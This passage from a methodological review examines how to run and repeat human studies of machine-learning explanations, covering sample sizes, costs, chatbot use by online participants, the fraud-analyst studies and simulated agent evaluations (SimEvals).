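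### Exclusions and analysis

Researchers often exclude people who fail attention checks or finish implausibly fast. They should not exclude people for scoring badly, because those may be the people the explanation failed to help. Baer and colleagues set their exclusion rules in advance and did not have to exclude anyone. Two people withdrew from the group with the least faithful explanations, and the researchers replaced them.

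Treating each answer as independent is a tempting mistake in the analysis, because one person's answers tend to be right or wrong together. In Baer and colleagues' study, the top two groups had 51 people each, and each person answered 20 test questions, which makes 1,020 answers per group. Treating those answers as independent gives a standard error of 2.1 points for the 6.6-point difference between the groups, which makes the result look highly significant. The correct standard error, calculated from each person's score, is 4.2 points, and the result is inconclusive. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues handled the same problem with mixed-effects models, which estimate each person's general tendency separately from the effect of the condition.

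### Expertise and prior beliefs

How much an explanation helps can depend on who reads it. Rong and colleagues describe a study where explanations improved novices' performance but lowered experts'. They also warn against using computer science students to test an explanation meant for bank customers, because the students may already know how such explanations work.

Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, examined how knowledge of a subject affects the way people judge explanations. They recruited 22 computer science students and 22 doctors for three tasks:

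- **Chest x-rays.** Telling pneumonia from a collapsed lung, which doctors know how to do and students don't.
- **Butterfly sexes.** Telling male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers taught only to the students.
- **Butterfly species.** Telling monarchs from similar-looking viceroys, which they taught to everyone.

The butterfly tasks helped to separate the effects of knowledge and profession. The students were the experts on one task. On the other, both groups had the same knowledge, and their ratings did not differ significantly.

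For each image, participants saw a saliency map and its faithfulness score, which was either very high or very low. The map highlighted either the region an expert would look at or an irrelevant one. The researchers drew the maps by hand and made up the scores. Participants then rated whether they would recommend the model, from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much each property raised the average rating, with statistically significant results in bold.

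| Group and task | Agreement with expert knowledge, faithful maps | Agreement with expert knowledge, unfaithful maps | Faithfulness, maps that agree | Faithfulness, maps that disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, x-rays (experts) | **1.81** | **1.11** | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, butterfly sexes (experts) | **1.50** | **1.05** | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, x-rays (novices) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
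| Doctors, butterfly sexes (novices) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | **0.80** |

Han and colleagues conclude that experts base their trust on whether an explanation matches what they know, while laypeople base theirs on faithfulness. The evidence that experts prefer familiar-looking explanations is strong, but the evidence about laypeople is weak because only one of the four faithfulness effects for novices was significant. The experts may also have responded to faithfulness, since the largest faithfulness effect in the table, 0.82, came from doctors reading x-rays and narrowly missed the significance threshold after a correction for 36 tests. (The paper gives that threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05/36 is about 0.0014, which fits the results it marks as significant.) Each combination of faithfulness and agreement appeared on only one image per task, so some of the differences may come from the images.

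The experiment measured trust, so it doesn't show whether faithful explanations helped anyone perform better, but it does suggest how a usefulness study could go wrong. If a model relies on something doctors consider irrelevant, a faithful explanation will look wrong to them, and they may disregard it. A study with doctors could then find no benefit from faithfulness where a study with laypeople would find one. Researchers could check for this by asking participants what they expect the model to use before showing them any explanations.

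### Willingness to think and effort

People also differ in how much they enjoy hard thinking, which psychologists measure with a "need for cognition" questionnaire. This trait seems likely to matter for explanations that take work to read, but Rong and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems that found no significant effect of such traits on how explanations affected trust. The questionnaire is still worth including because it may help explain why some people learn from an explanation and others don't.

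Effort is harder to measure. Baer and colleagues estimated that their study would take 20 minutes, but half the participants finished within 12 minutes and 18 seconds. Participants may have rushed, or the estimate may have been too high, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully verify effort. They paid everyone the same amount, as did Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. A bonus for correct answers gives people a reason to try, and *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* added a performance bonus to its fixed pay.

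### Participants who ask a chatbot

Online participants can now have a chatbot answer for them. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on how often this happens, in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used it at least weekly with records of 712,930 study submissions from December 2022 to February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 1 percent of submissions. About 68 percent of the workers had used it this way at least once, but 5 percent of them accounted for 64 percent of the cases.

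The true rate could be higher, because about three-quarters of these workers also used other chatbots, and the researchers didn't collect those histories. It could also be lower, because workers who rarely use ChatGPT were not in the sample.

Other studies give higher figures. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025. They flagged people who admitted using a chatbot or whose copying and pasting suggested it. These made up 8 percent of participants on Prolific, or only four out of 50, and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk. Anyone repeating the apartment experiments today should therefore recruit somewhere other than Mechanical Turk.

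Common safeguards work unevenly:

- **Comprehension checks** caught some suspected chatbot users. Across Xu and Malkin's surveys, 67 percent of them passed, compared with 91 percent of other participants.
- **Speed limits** would not have caught them, because they were no faster than anyone else.
- **Asking people not to use AI** coincided with a fall from four suspected users to none on Prolific, but with 50 people in each group this could be chance.
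- **Blocking copy and paste** on Mechanical Turk led to many useless answers. About 29 percent of participants wrote things like "yes" in reply to open questions, or something unrelated.

AI use is hard to catch with Prolific's chatbot detector in simulation studies, because participants mostly click on an answer and the detector does not screen choices, ratings or other restricted answers. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of AI-assisted submissions involved such answers. Researchers approved payment for 99.6 percent of assisted submissions, including all 60 reviewed cases where the instructions had banned AI.

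Programs that complete a whole study on their own seem to be rare for now. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a benchmark in which 98 percent of Prolific participants but only 17 percent of AI agents passed a video attention check. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study of several survey companies in which a detector flagged about 16 percent of 400 responses from one company. Prolific developed the detector and paid for the study.

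A small share of chatbot answers does limited damage if they are spread evenly across the groups. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation from *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* in which 10 percent assistance shrank an effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations. Uneven use would be worse, because if a confusing explanation drives more people to ask a chatbot, that group's scores will partly measure how well the chatbot reads the explanation. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, participants with a college education were among those more likely to say they had used AI writing help, and Baer and colleagues recruited only people with degrees.

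### How many people each group needs

For a one-sided test at the 5 percent level with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of people per group is:

$$n = \frac{6.18\,(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2)}{\delta^2}$$

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of people's scores in the two groups, and δ is the difference to detect. The 6.18 is (1.645 + 0.842)², where both numbers are quantiles of the normal distribution.

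The standard deviations are the hardest part to estimate, because the researcher needs them before running the study. Baer and colleagues assumed that people's accuracy would be spread evenly between 35 and 95 percent, which gives a standard deviation of 0.60/√12 = 0.173. With 50 people per group, the smallest detectable difference is then √(6.18 × 2 × 0.173² / 50) = 0.086, or 8.6 percentage points.

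The actual standard deviations in the top two groups were 0.237 and 0.179. Detecting the observed gap of 6.6 points would take 6.18 × (0.237² + 0.179²) / 0.066², or about 125 people per group. With about 50 per group, the experiment had slightly less than an even chance of detecting a true gap of that size. A pilot would have given a better estimate of the variation. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a pilot to plan their first experiment.

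Doubling the test from 20 questions to 40 would reduce the number of people needed per group only from 125 to about 112, because most of the variation comes from real differences between people. Careless participants have a larger effect. If 20 percent of each group answered at random, the gap between the groups would shrink by 20 percent, and the study would need about 125 / 0.8² = 195 people per group.

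### What the study costs

Baer and colleagues paid £3 per person. That is £9 an hour for their estimated 20 minutes, or nearly £15 an hour at the median time people took. Xu and Malkin paid $15 an hour, and participants in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* earned £8.95 an hour on average. At £3 each, this is what it would cost to compare eight explanation methods and a no-explanation control, with separate participants in every group:

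| Gap to detect (points) | People per group | People for one task | Pay for one task | Pay for three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 495 | £1,485 | £4,455 |
| 6.6 | 125 | 1,125 | £3,375 | £10,125 |
| 5 | 218 | 1,962 | £5,886 | £17,658 |
| 3 | 606 | 5,454 | £16,362 | £49,086 |

These figures leave out website fees, pilots and the researchers' time. They also assume that scores vary as much as in Baer and colleagues' top two groups. Detecting a gap half as large would cost four times as much, which matters because two good methods probably differ less from each other than either does from no explanation. Comparing all eight methods with the control also means eight chances of a false positive. A standard correction raises the 125 people per group to about 225, and the pay for three tasks from £10,125 to about £18,200.

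Most studies are much smaller. Rong and colleagues put the average between-subjects study without expert participants at around 350 people, which is not quite enough for three groups of 125. That is enough to properly test one method, or perhaps two methods, against a control. Colin and colleagues compared six methods on three tasks, but with about 30 people per group, they could reliably detect only gaps of about 13 points or more, if their scores varied as much.

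Large groups suit a study of whether one method beats another, but to find out whether faithfulness predicts usefulness, it is more efficient to test more methods with fewer people each. Suppose the true correlation is 0.7, the faithfulness metric has no measurement error, and the methods' true usefulness has a standard deviation of 5 points. With 1,125 people, a researcher could test nine methods on 125 people each. The expected correlation would be 0.66, which is not quite significant with nine methods. About the same number of people could test 28 methods in groups of 40. Noisier scores would lower the expected correlation to 0.58, but that is clearly significant with 28 methods. The difficulty is that the researcher would have to run all 28 methods on the same model and display their explanations in comparable ways.

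The main limit on studies with professionals is how many will take part. Han and colleagues emailed every doctor listed at one Boston hospital and every radiologist at another, and 22 doctors responded. Rong and colleagues mention studies with 14 medical professionals and with five radiologists, and cite a review of 73 sources on expertise, most of which had between five and ten experts. Professionals are also expensive to pay. At an assumed £100 an hour, 20 minutes each from 1,125 doctors would cost £37,500, and three tasks would cost £112,500.

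A study that split 22 doctors into two groups of 11 could detect only gaps of about 22 points or more. If each doctor saw both conditions, and their scores in the two had a correlation of 0.5, the study could detect a gap of about 11 points. Studies with experts therefore often use within-subjects designs, despite the risk that people carry over what they learned in one condition to the other.

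## Repeating a usefulness study

A significant result in a single usefulness study could come from chance, a software bug or some peculiarity of the task. Researchers can check it in three ways:

- **Re-analysis** means doing new calculations on the original responses. It can reveal a mistake in the analysis, but not an unlucky sample.
- **A direct repeat** runs the same study on new people. It can reveal an unlucky sample, but it copies any flaw in the design.
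- **A new design** tests the same claim with a different task, model or measure. It shows how widely the claim holds, but if the result changes, the reason may be unclear.

Re-analysis needs every participant's raw answers, the correct answers and the rules for excluding people. A direct repeat needs the instructions, interface, inputs and explanations exactly as participants saw them. If nobody saved the explanations, it also needs the trained model and the explanation method's settings. For LIME, these include the random seed and the number of altered copies made of each input. A study with a new design can start from a clear statement of the claim, but a different result is easier to interpret if the model is the same.

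Re-analysis can also explain an old result. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-examines two experiments in which people judged texts with an AI's help. Explanations reliably improved decisions about whether a text was deceptive. They did little to improve decisions about whether a text was positive or negative, because they gave people almost no information they lacked.

### Two studies of the same fraud analysts

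An online retailer uses a model to score card payments for fraud risk. The system approves low-risk payments, declines high-risk ones and sends most of the uncertain ones to professional analysts. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations helped three of these analysts.

The analysts first judged 200 payments from the payment details alone, then 200 more with the model's fraud score. Finally, they judged 300 payments with each of three explanation methods: LIME and two methods for tree-based models, TreeInterpreter and a version of SHAP. Each explanation listed the six features that contributed most to the score.

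*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested the same methods with the same analysts, but under more realistic conditions.

| | 2021 study | 2022 study |
|---|---|---|
| Share of payments that were fraudulent | 50% | 15%, the real rate |
| Measure of correct decisions | Accuracy | Percent dollar regret |
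| Analysts' choices | Approve or decline | Approve, decline or pass to a senior analyst |
| Payments per condition | 200 or 300 | 500 |
| Fake explanations for comparison | None | Random features, and irrelevant ones such as the seconds in the payment time |
| Questions after each decision | Only with explanations | In every condition |

Percent dollar regret (PDR) is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions. With the values that Amarasinghe and colleagues chose, it is:

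$$\text{PDR} = \frac{3 \times \text{value of approved frauds} + 0.8 \times \text{value of declined legitimate sales}}{4 \times \text{value of all legitimate sales}}$$

A legitimate sale counts four times its value because the customer's later purchases should add three times that value. Declining one carries a 50 percent chance of losing the sale and a 10 percent chance of losing the later purchases, so the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.8 times the sale's value. An approved fraud costs more because the retailer loses the goods, pays fees and may attract more fraud. Payments passed to a senior analyst count as correct but add ten minutes to the decision time.

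Suppose an analyst reviews 20 payments of $100 each, of which three are fraudulent. Approving all of them gives 85 percent accuracy and a PDR of 900 / 6,800 = 13.2 percent. If the analyst catches all three frauds and wrongly declines five legitimate sales, accuracy is only 75 percent, but the PDR falls to 400 / 6,800 = 5.9 percent.

| Information shown | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | PDR, 2022 (low is good) | Seconds, 2022 |
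|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79.2 |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 10.0% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 9.7% | 62.2 |

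In the 2021 study, analysts were less accurate with the score than without it, and explanations seemed to recover much of the lost accuracy. In the 2022 study, explanations did not significantly change PDR or accuracy compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made analysts significantly slower. Real explanations did no better than random ones. Analysts still felt more confident with real explanations. They were sure of 36 percent of their decisions with LIME, compared with 24 percent with the score alone.

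The two studies' results on explanations differ less than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest when they call their conclusions drastically different from the earlier ones. Neither study found that adding explanations to the score significantly improved accuracy. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe the 2021 accuracy gain as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not. SHAP's gain over the score alone was 8.7 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points even if every decision was independent. The effect of the score itself reversed more clearly. It lowered accuracy by 11 points in 2021 and raised it by almost 6 in 2022, and both changes were significant at the 10 percent level that the two studies used.

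Accuracy is also hard to compare between the studies. With 15 percent fraud, approving everything would have been 85 percent accurate, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. The share of fraud they caught is a fairer comparison. In 2021, analysts caught 25 percent with the score alone and 26 to 31 percent with explanations. In 2022, analysts caught 49 percent with the score alone and 38 to 41 percent with explanations. These differences were not significant either, and each condition in 2022 had only about 75 frauds.

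Because so much changed at once, nobody can say which change mattered. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that analysts who expect fraud to be rare may do badly when half the payments are fraudulent. Varying only the fraud rate would test this. A direct repeat of the 2021 study would have shown whether its results were stable.

The studies also share some weaknesses. Both showed the details first, then the score, then the explanations, so practice may account for some of the gain in speed. In the 2022 study, SHAP explanations came first and fake ones last, by which time analysts may have learned to ignore explanations. Both studies used the retailer's only three analysts, so neither shows how other analysts would perform.

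In *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations*, Martin, Chen and colleagues (2023) recalculated the 2022 study's PDR with the score alone for a simulated re-run and got 9.2 percent instead of the published 8.9. They suspect that they excluded warm-up payments or prepared the data differently. Three of the four researchers had worked on the 2022 study, so an outsider would probably have had more trouble matching its numbers. The published formula could also mislead people, because it adds the cost of missed fraud while the paper sets that cost to −3. Anyone who used both as printed would find that missing fraud improves the result.

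### Missing information and hidden errors

The best evidence on how often researchers can repeat studies with people comes from ReproHum, a project that repeats human evaluations of language systems with about 20 partner laboratories. For *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws* (2023), Belz, Thomson and colleagues searched a leading conference and a leading journal for suitable papers from 2018 to 2022. They left out evaluations that would cost over $2,000 to repeat or that needed specialists such as doctors.

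| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| Matched the search | 177 |
| Suitable for repeating | 116 |
| Authors replied | 45 |
| Authors supplied enough information to continue | 20 |
| All the main details were clear for at least one experiment | 15 |

For fewer than 5 percent of the 116 papers, enough had been published to repeat the study without the authors' help. In 59 of the 116, even the number of participants was unclear. When authors replied but couldn't help, it was usually because they had left their position, often as graduate students, and nobody had kept the files.

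*Non-Repeatable Experiments and Non-Reproducible Results* (Belz, Thomson and colleagues, 2023) checked the 5 percent figure by examining 26 experiments from 20 randomly chosen papers. The papers made the dataset clear for all 26 experiments, the number of participants for only 14, and the detailed instructions for only three. Only one of the 20 papers provided both the interface and the outputs that participants judged.

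With access to the files, Thomson, Reiter and Belz found flaws in all six of the experiments that ReproHum first chose to repeat, as they report in *Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP* (2024). In one, a program that counted factual errors recorded only the last error in each sentence. In another, the published script would have shown participants one system's outputs twice and left out another system's. The original researchers said they had introduced this mistake while tidying the code after the experiment, so anyone who reused the script would have unknowingly run a different experiment.

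### How close the results came

A repeat can give a different number but support the same conclusion. *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics* (2022) distinguishes between reproducing a value, a finding and a conclusion. If the lender's attributions raised accuracy by 15 points in one study and 8 in the next, the second study would reproduce the finding that staff do better with attributions, but not the value.

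Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, measured the difference in values with a coefficient of variation. This is the standard deviation of the original and repeated scores as a percentage of their average, adjusted for the small number of scores. With only two scores, it is almost exactly the gap between them as a percentage of their average, with scores measured from the bottom of the scale. They call coefficients up to about 10 good, up to about 30 medium and anything higher poor. Of 26 evaluations repeated between 2023 and 2025, eight had good coefficients, 13 medium and five poor.

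One system for writing questions about children's stories got an average readability rating of 4.71 out of 5 in the original study and 3.85 in the repeat. The scale starts at 1, so after subtracting 1 from each rating, the gap of 0.86 is about 26 percent of their average, 3.28. The three sources of questions in that experiment still ranked in the same order. In a different experiment, two people checked scientific definitions from three systems and found errors in 16, 33 and 67 percent of them, respectively. Two new people found errors in 57, 51 and 54 percent, so the original ranking did not hold.

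Experiments with more evaluators were usually more reproducible. Of the 14 experiments with at least seven evaluators, 13 had a coefficient below 23. Asking evaluators to choose between outputs was also more reproducible, on average, than asking them to rate each one separately. The two least reproducible results came from asking people to count things.

These findings are only a rough guide to usefulness studies. Of the 28 experiments that Belz and colleagues examined in detail in 2023, 26 collected opinions about the quality of a text, and only two measured something objective. The experiments they could repeat also came from unusually cooperative authors.

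### Repeats of explanation studies

One of the ReproHum repeats did involve explanations. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, asked three doctoral students to rank three explanations of the fact-checking verdict for each of 40 claims by how well they covered the important points, as people had in the original study. In both studies, explanations written by people ranked first, followed by those from a system that had also learned to predict the verdict, then those from a system trained only to explain. This supports the original result, but the rankings measure people's opinions of the explanations, not whether the explanations helped anyone.

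Direct repeats of usefulness studies are hard to find, and most come from the original researchers. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) reports an experiment with 221 people and a repeat with 270. People learned more from an AI's explanations than from minimal feedback on their answers, and every significant difference in the first experiment was also significant in the repeat. The repeat is good evidence that the results weren't due to chance, but a team repeating its own experiment may carry over a software bug or unclear instruction.

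Partial repeats are a little more common. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated their apartment experiment with lower prices. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (2022) reports two experiments. The first was too small, and the second reused its materials with 271 people, half of whom also saw a note about correlation and causation. Colin and colleagues based their husky task on an earlier paper, using the same type of classifier and similar pictures but a new test.

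### What a failed repeat means

A common rule is that a repeat succeeds if its result is statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. *Using Large Language Models to Create AI Personas for Replication* (2024) applies this rule to 133 published findings.

What we can conclude from a failed repeat depends on its power, the chance that a study detects a real effect. If the effect is real and the original study had 40 percent power, a repeat of the same size has a 60 percent chance of missing significance, even if the original result was significant.

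Suppose researchers test 1,000 possible effects with 40 percent power, and half of them are real. They will get about 200 significant results from the real effects and 25 false positives. If they repeat all 225 studies with the same sample size, 120 of the real effects and about 24 of the false ones will fail to repeat. So 120 of the 144 effects that fail, or 83 percent, are real. If the repeats had 90 percent power, only 20 real effects would fail, and slightly less than half of the effects that failed would be real.

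Planning a larger repeat is hard because published effects tend to be too large. When a study has 40 percent power, only an overestimate can reach significance, and the significant estimates are on average about 57 percent too high. A repeat designed from such an estimate to have 80 percent power would actually have about 43 percent. Reaching 80 percent would take about 2.7 times as many people as the original study.

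Comparing and combining the studies' estimates is often better than counting how many results were significant. Suppose the first study finds a gain of 10 points and the repeat finds 5, each with a margin of error of 8. The second result is not significant, but it doesn't conflict with the first, because the 5-point difference between them is within its margin of error of about 11 points. Their average is a gain of 7.5 points with a margin of 5.7, which is significant. This average will be too high if the first study became known only because its result was significant.

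### Making repeats more informative

Preregistration would have prevented some of the arbitrary exclusions of people and answers that Thomson and colleagues found, but not the coding errors. For those, they recommend running pilots and having a second researcher check the code.

Releasing the materials solves the most common problem and can make a repeat fairly cheap. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022) released its data, model, instruction videos, code and the study itself. The researchers had spent about £5,000, including pilots and software licences, and estimated that a repeat would cost about £2,500, or £1,400 to compare only one explanation method with the baseline. Some data can't be released, such as a retailer's records of its customers' card payments, but the retailer could still release the instructions, analysis code and anonymized decisions.

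An equivalence test checks whether the data can rule out any effect large enough to matter, which Baer and colleagues did with a 10-point limit. In the fraud study, the figures from Martin and colleagues put the PDR at 9.7 percent with SHAP and 9.2 percent with the score alone. If the errors are independent, the intervals around these figures imply that SHAP could have changed the PDR by anywhere from −2.4 to +3.4 points. A reduction of 2 points would recover more than a fifth of the lost revenue, so the study found no evidence of a benefit but did not rule out a valuable one. Narrowing the interval to 1 point either way would take about 4,200 payments per condition.

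Repeating a study at several sites shows how much the result depends on who takes part. In one ReproHum case, four people compared two systems for summarizing documents. One laboratory repeated the experiment and agreed with the original about which system was better, while a second found the opposite. Either repeat alone would have misled readers about how stable the result was. By contrast, when two laboratories each recruited 120 people to judge which paraphrase was closest in meaning to a sentence, both got the same ranking as the original study. A study of explanations could be repeated with fraud analysts at several retailers, which would also address the problem of having only three participants.

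### When the model is out of date

By the time someone repeats a study, the explained model may have changed or disappeared. *What Limits Us?* (2026), a survey of the limitations that language researchers report, includes a paper whose authors warn that their GPT-4 results may be hard to reproduce if the service changes. Hong and Roth's study of GPT-4's explanations has the same problem. Anyone with the saved questions, answers and explanations could repeat the test on new people without GPT-4. But testing a new follow-up question would require GPT-4's answer to it, and a newer version might answer differently.

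Even if a study is repeated perfectly with an old model, the results may not apply to current ones. If the repeat uses only a new model, a different result could mean either that the original was wrong or that the models differ. Researchers can separate these possibilities by randomly assigning some participants to see the old model's saved outputs and explanations and others to see a new model's. This roughly doubles the number of participants needed, and it is possible only if the original researchers saved everything that participants saw.

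## Trained agents as simulated participants

Comparing eight explanation methods on three tasks could cost more than £10,000 in participants' pay, and repeating the study would cost as much again. A trained agent is a much cheaper substitute. It is a machine-learning model that gets the same information as a participant and learns to answer the same questions. If an explanation doesn't improve the agent's answers, it may not be worth testing on people.

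*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* turned this idea into a general procedure called SimEvals (simulated evaluations).

### How to train an agent

If the lender wanted to know which explanations would help its phone staff predict the model's decisions, the procedure would go like this:

1. Build an observation for each application, containing everything a participant would see. For SHAP, that is the four facts about the applicant and their four SHAP values, or eight numbers.
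2. Label each observation with the right answer, which here is the model's decision.
3. Train an agent on some of the observations and their labels.
4. Test it on observations it has not seen, and record its accuracy.
5. Repeat this with a new agent for every other explanation method, and with one that gets no explanation.

The labels are the correct answers, so the procedure needs no data from people. The researcher doesn't have to know how an explanation should help, because the agent searches for any pattern that links the explanation to the correct answer.

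Some questions are about a whole model, such as whether it has a certain fault. Such a question has only one answer per model, so the researchers trained a new model for each observation and planted the fault in about half of the models.

Their agents were small neural networks trained on up to 1,000 observations and tested on 250 new ones. For tabular data, this doesn't require specialized hardware.

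### Agents and people on three tasks

The researchers compared agents with people on three tasks:

- **Forward simulation.** Predict whether a model will classify someone in the census as a high earner. The human results came from Hase and Bansal's experiment.
- **Counterfactual reasoning.** A model prices furniture by height and length. Say whether a longer item would cost more.
- **Finding a fault.** Say whether a model learned from faulty data, in which the average age of 38 replaced the real ages of some high earners.

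For each of the last two tasks, the researchers recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk, 20 for each kind of information. Each participant answered 15 practice questions with feedback and 15 test questions without it. The margins of error for people are at the 95 percent level.

| Task | Explanation | Agent accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 100% | 81.9% ± 8.8 |
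| | Anchor | 93.7% | 75.8% ± 8.5 |
| | None | 88.7% | 70.7% ± 6.9 |
| Counterfactual reasoning | LIME | 99.7% | 69.4% ± 12.4 |
| | SHAP | 64.9% | 41.4% ± 6.1 |
| | GAM | 63.5% | 45.7% ± 7.2 |
| | None | 60.3% | 48.6% ± 5.6 |
| Finding a fault | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% ± 11.5 |
| | GAM | 100% | 64.4% ± 7.2 |
| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% ± 5.4 |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% ± 5.2 |

A GAM (generalized additive model) adds up a separate curve for each feature, so each feature's contribution can be read directly from the model.

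When agents did much better with some explanations than with others, so did people. Both did far better with LIME on counterfactual reasoning, and with SHAP and GAM on finding a fault. Small differences between agents' scores did not predict people's results. On counterfactual reasoning, agents did slightly better with SHAP than with GAM, and slightly better with GAM than with no explanation. People's average scores were in the opposite order, though none of the three differed significantly from the others. The paper therefore advises researchers to act only on clear gaps between agents' scores.

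The counterfactual task also shows how a faithful explanation can lack the information a task needs. In a simplified version of the study's pricing formula, length contributes −(length − 12)² to the price, and lengths vary evenly from 7 to 17. The average contribution is −8.3. For an item of length 13, length contributes −1, so its SHAP value is −1 + 8.3 = +7.3. An item of length 11 has the same SHAP value for length, but making the first item longer would lower its price, while making the second longer would raise it.

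SHAP's values are correct for both items, since length does add 7.3 to each price compared with the average, but they don't answer the question. LIME fits a straight line near each item, with a slope of about −2 for the first and +2 for the second, so the sign of the slope gives the answer.

The forward simulation results are weaker evidence than the table suggests. The human figures are Hase and Bansal's overall results for census records, which combine their forward and counterfactual tests. In their forward test, people predicted outputs for new inputs without seeing explanations for those inputs, whereas the agents got an explanation for every test input.

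The LIME explanations also included an estimate of the model's prediction, which almost gives away the answer. When the researchers removed everything but the LIME weights, agent accuracy after 1,000 training observations fell from 100 to 96.3 percent. With 16, 32 or 100 training observations, agents did worse with the LIME weights than with Anchor, so the ranking no longer matched the human one.

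### Information and the ability to use it

An agent's accuracy shows how much information about the right answer it can extract from what a participant would see, but not whether people can do the same. With LIME, agents answered almost every counterfactual question correctly, while people averaged 69.4 percent. People's scores had a standard deviation of 28 points because many worked out how to use LIME's numbers and others did not.

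The result also depends on the type of agent. The researchers repeated the counterfactual task with LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. After training on 16 observations with LIME explanations, the LightGBM agent was 48 percent accurate, no better than guessing. After 64, it was 99.6 percent accurate. The original neural network needed only four observations to reach 92.9 percent. Human participants got 15 practice questions, so a researcher who gave the LightGBM agent a similar amount of practice would have wrongly rejected LIME.

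A low score can therefore mean that the explanation contains no useful information or that the agent failed to find it. In another test with pictures of dogs, agents tried to detect mislabelled training data. They were more than 95 percent accurate when given the classifier's prediction, but only 50 to 65 percent accurate when given saliency maps. This fits an earlier study in which people relied on the predictions and not the maps, but it doesn't prove that the maps were uninformative.

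Training an agent on too many examples can hide the benefit of an explanation, because the agent learns the model's behaviour from the examples alone. On the forward simulation task, agents without explanations were 82.3 percent accurate after 16 examples and 88.7 percent accurate after 1,000. A person who sees only 16 examples has more to gain from an explanation than an agent that sees 1,000.

Agents are good at showing when participants would have too little information. Agents given SHAP explanations of one person's record were 63 percent accurate at finding the fault in the age data. Their accuracy rose to 84 percent with ten records and 99.8 percent with 100. The researchers therefore showed participants plots of 1,000 records at a time. But they needed pilots with people to discover that participants struggled with the counterfactual task when items had three or more features, so they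 reduced the number of features to two.

### The fraud analysts again

Martin and colleagues tested SimEvals on professional work by re-running the 2022 study in which explanations did not measurably help three fraud analysts. Each agent learned from 1,000 payments to predict which were fraudulent. For each payment, it received 112 details, the fraud score and, except in the control, an explanation listing six features. The researchers then tested the agent on the 500 payments that the analysts had judged with the same kind of explanation.

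The table shows percent dollar regret, the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, with 90 percent intervals. The first column of results comes from applying the fraud model's score directly.

| Explanation | Fraud model | Agent | Analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 9.7% (4.7–12.7) | 9.2% (6.8–11.2) |
| SHAP | 10.9% | 8.1% (5.2–10.5) | 9.7% (7.8–11.6) |
| TreeInterpreter | 10.2% | 7.1% (5.4–8.7) | 10.0% (8.1–11.9) |
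| LIME | 16.4% | 10.3% (6.1–13.1) | 11.6% (8.7–14.5) |

Explanations made no significant difference to the agents or the analysts. Martin and colleagues take this as initial evidence that agents can stand in for people when researchers choose which methods to test, though they acknowledge that the samples were small. This evidence is weak because two imprecise studies can easily both find no significant difference. The agent with TreeInterpreter lost about a quarter less revenue than the control agent, and even that difference was not significant.

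Agents and analysts also both did worst with LIME, but this apparent agreement may only mean that the LIME payments were harder. Each condition used different payments, and the fraud model by itself did worst on the LIME payments too.

An agent on this task could score well by copying the fraud score and ignoring everything else. Martin and colleagues checked for this and found that every agent did better than the fraud model, so the agents must have used other information. That information need not have come from the explanations, because the control agent saw no explanations and still cut the regret from 13.3 to 9.7 percent, presumably by using the payment details.

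The agents predicted the analysts' decisions on individual payments no better than the fraud score did. The agents' area under the ROC curve was between 0.68 and 0.73, and the fraud score's was between 0.70 and 0.73. This measure is the probability that a payment the analyst called fraudulent gets a higher score than one the analyst called legitimate, so random guessing would give 0.5.

Martin and colleagues then used agents to test a display without the payment details. Regret barely changed with TreeInterpreter (7.1 to 7.2 percent) and rose a little with SHAP (8.1 to 9.7), but it rose sharply with LIME (10.3 to 15.2). Analysts might therefore save time by looking only at the score and six features chosen by TreeInterpreter or SHAP. Support for this in interviews was mixed, because analysts said that almost any detail can matter when a payment is legitimate. A study with analysts would be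 needed to find out whether they can do without the payment details.

### Predictions made before the human study

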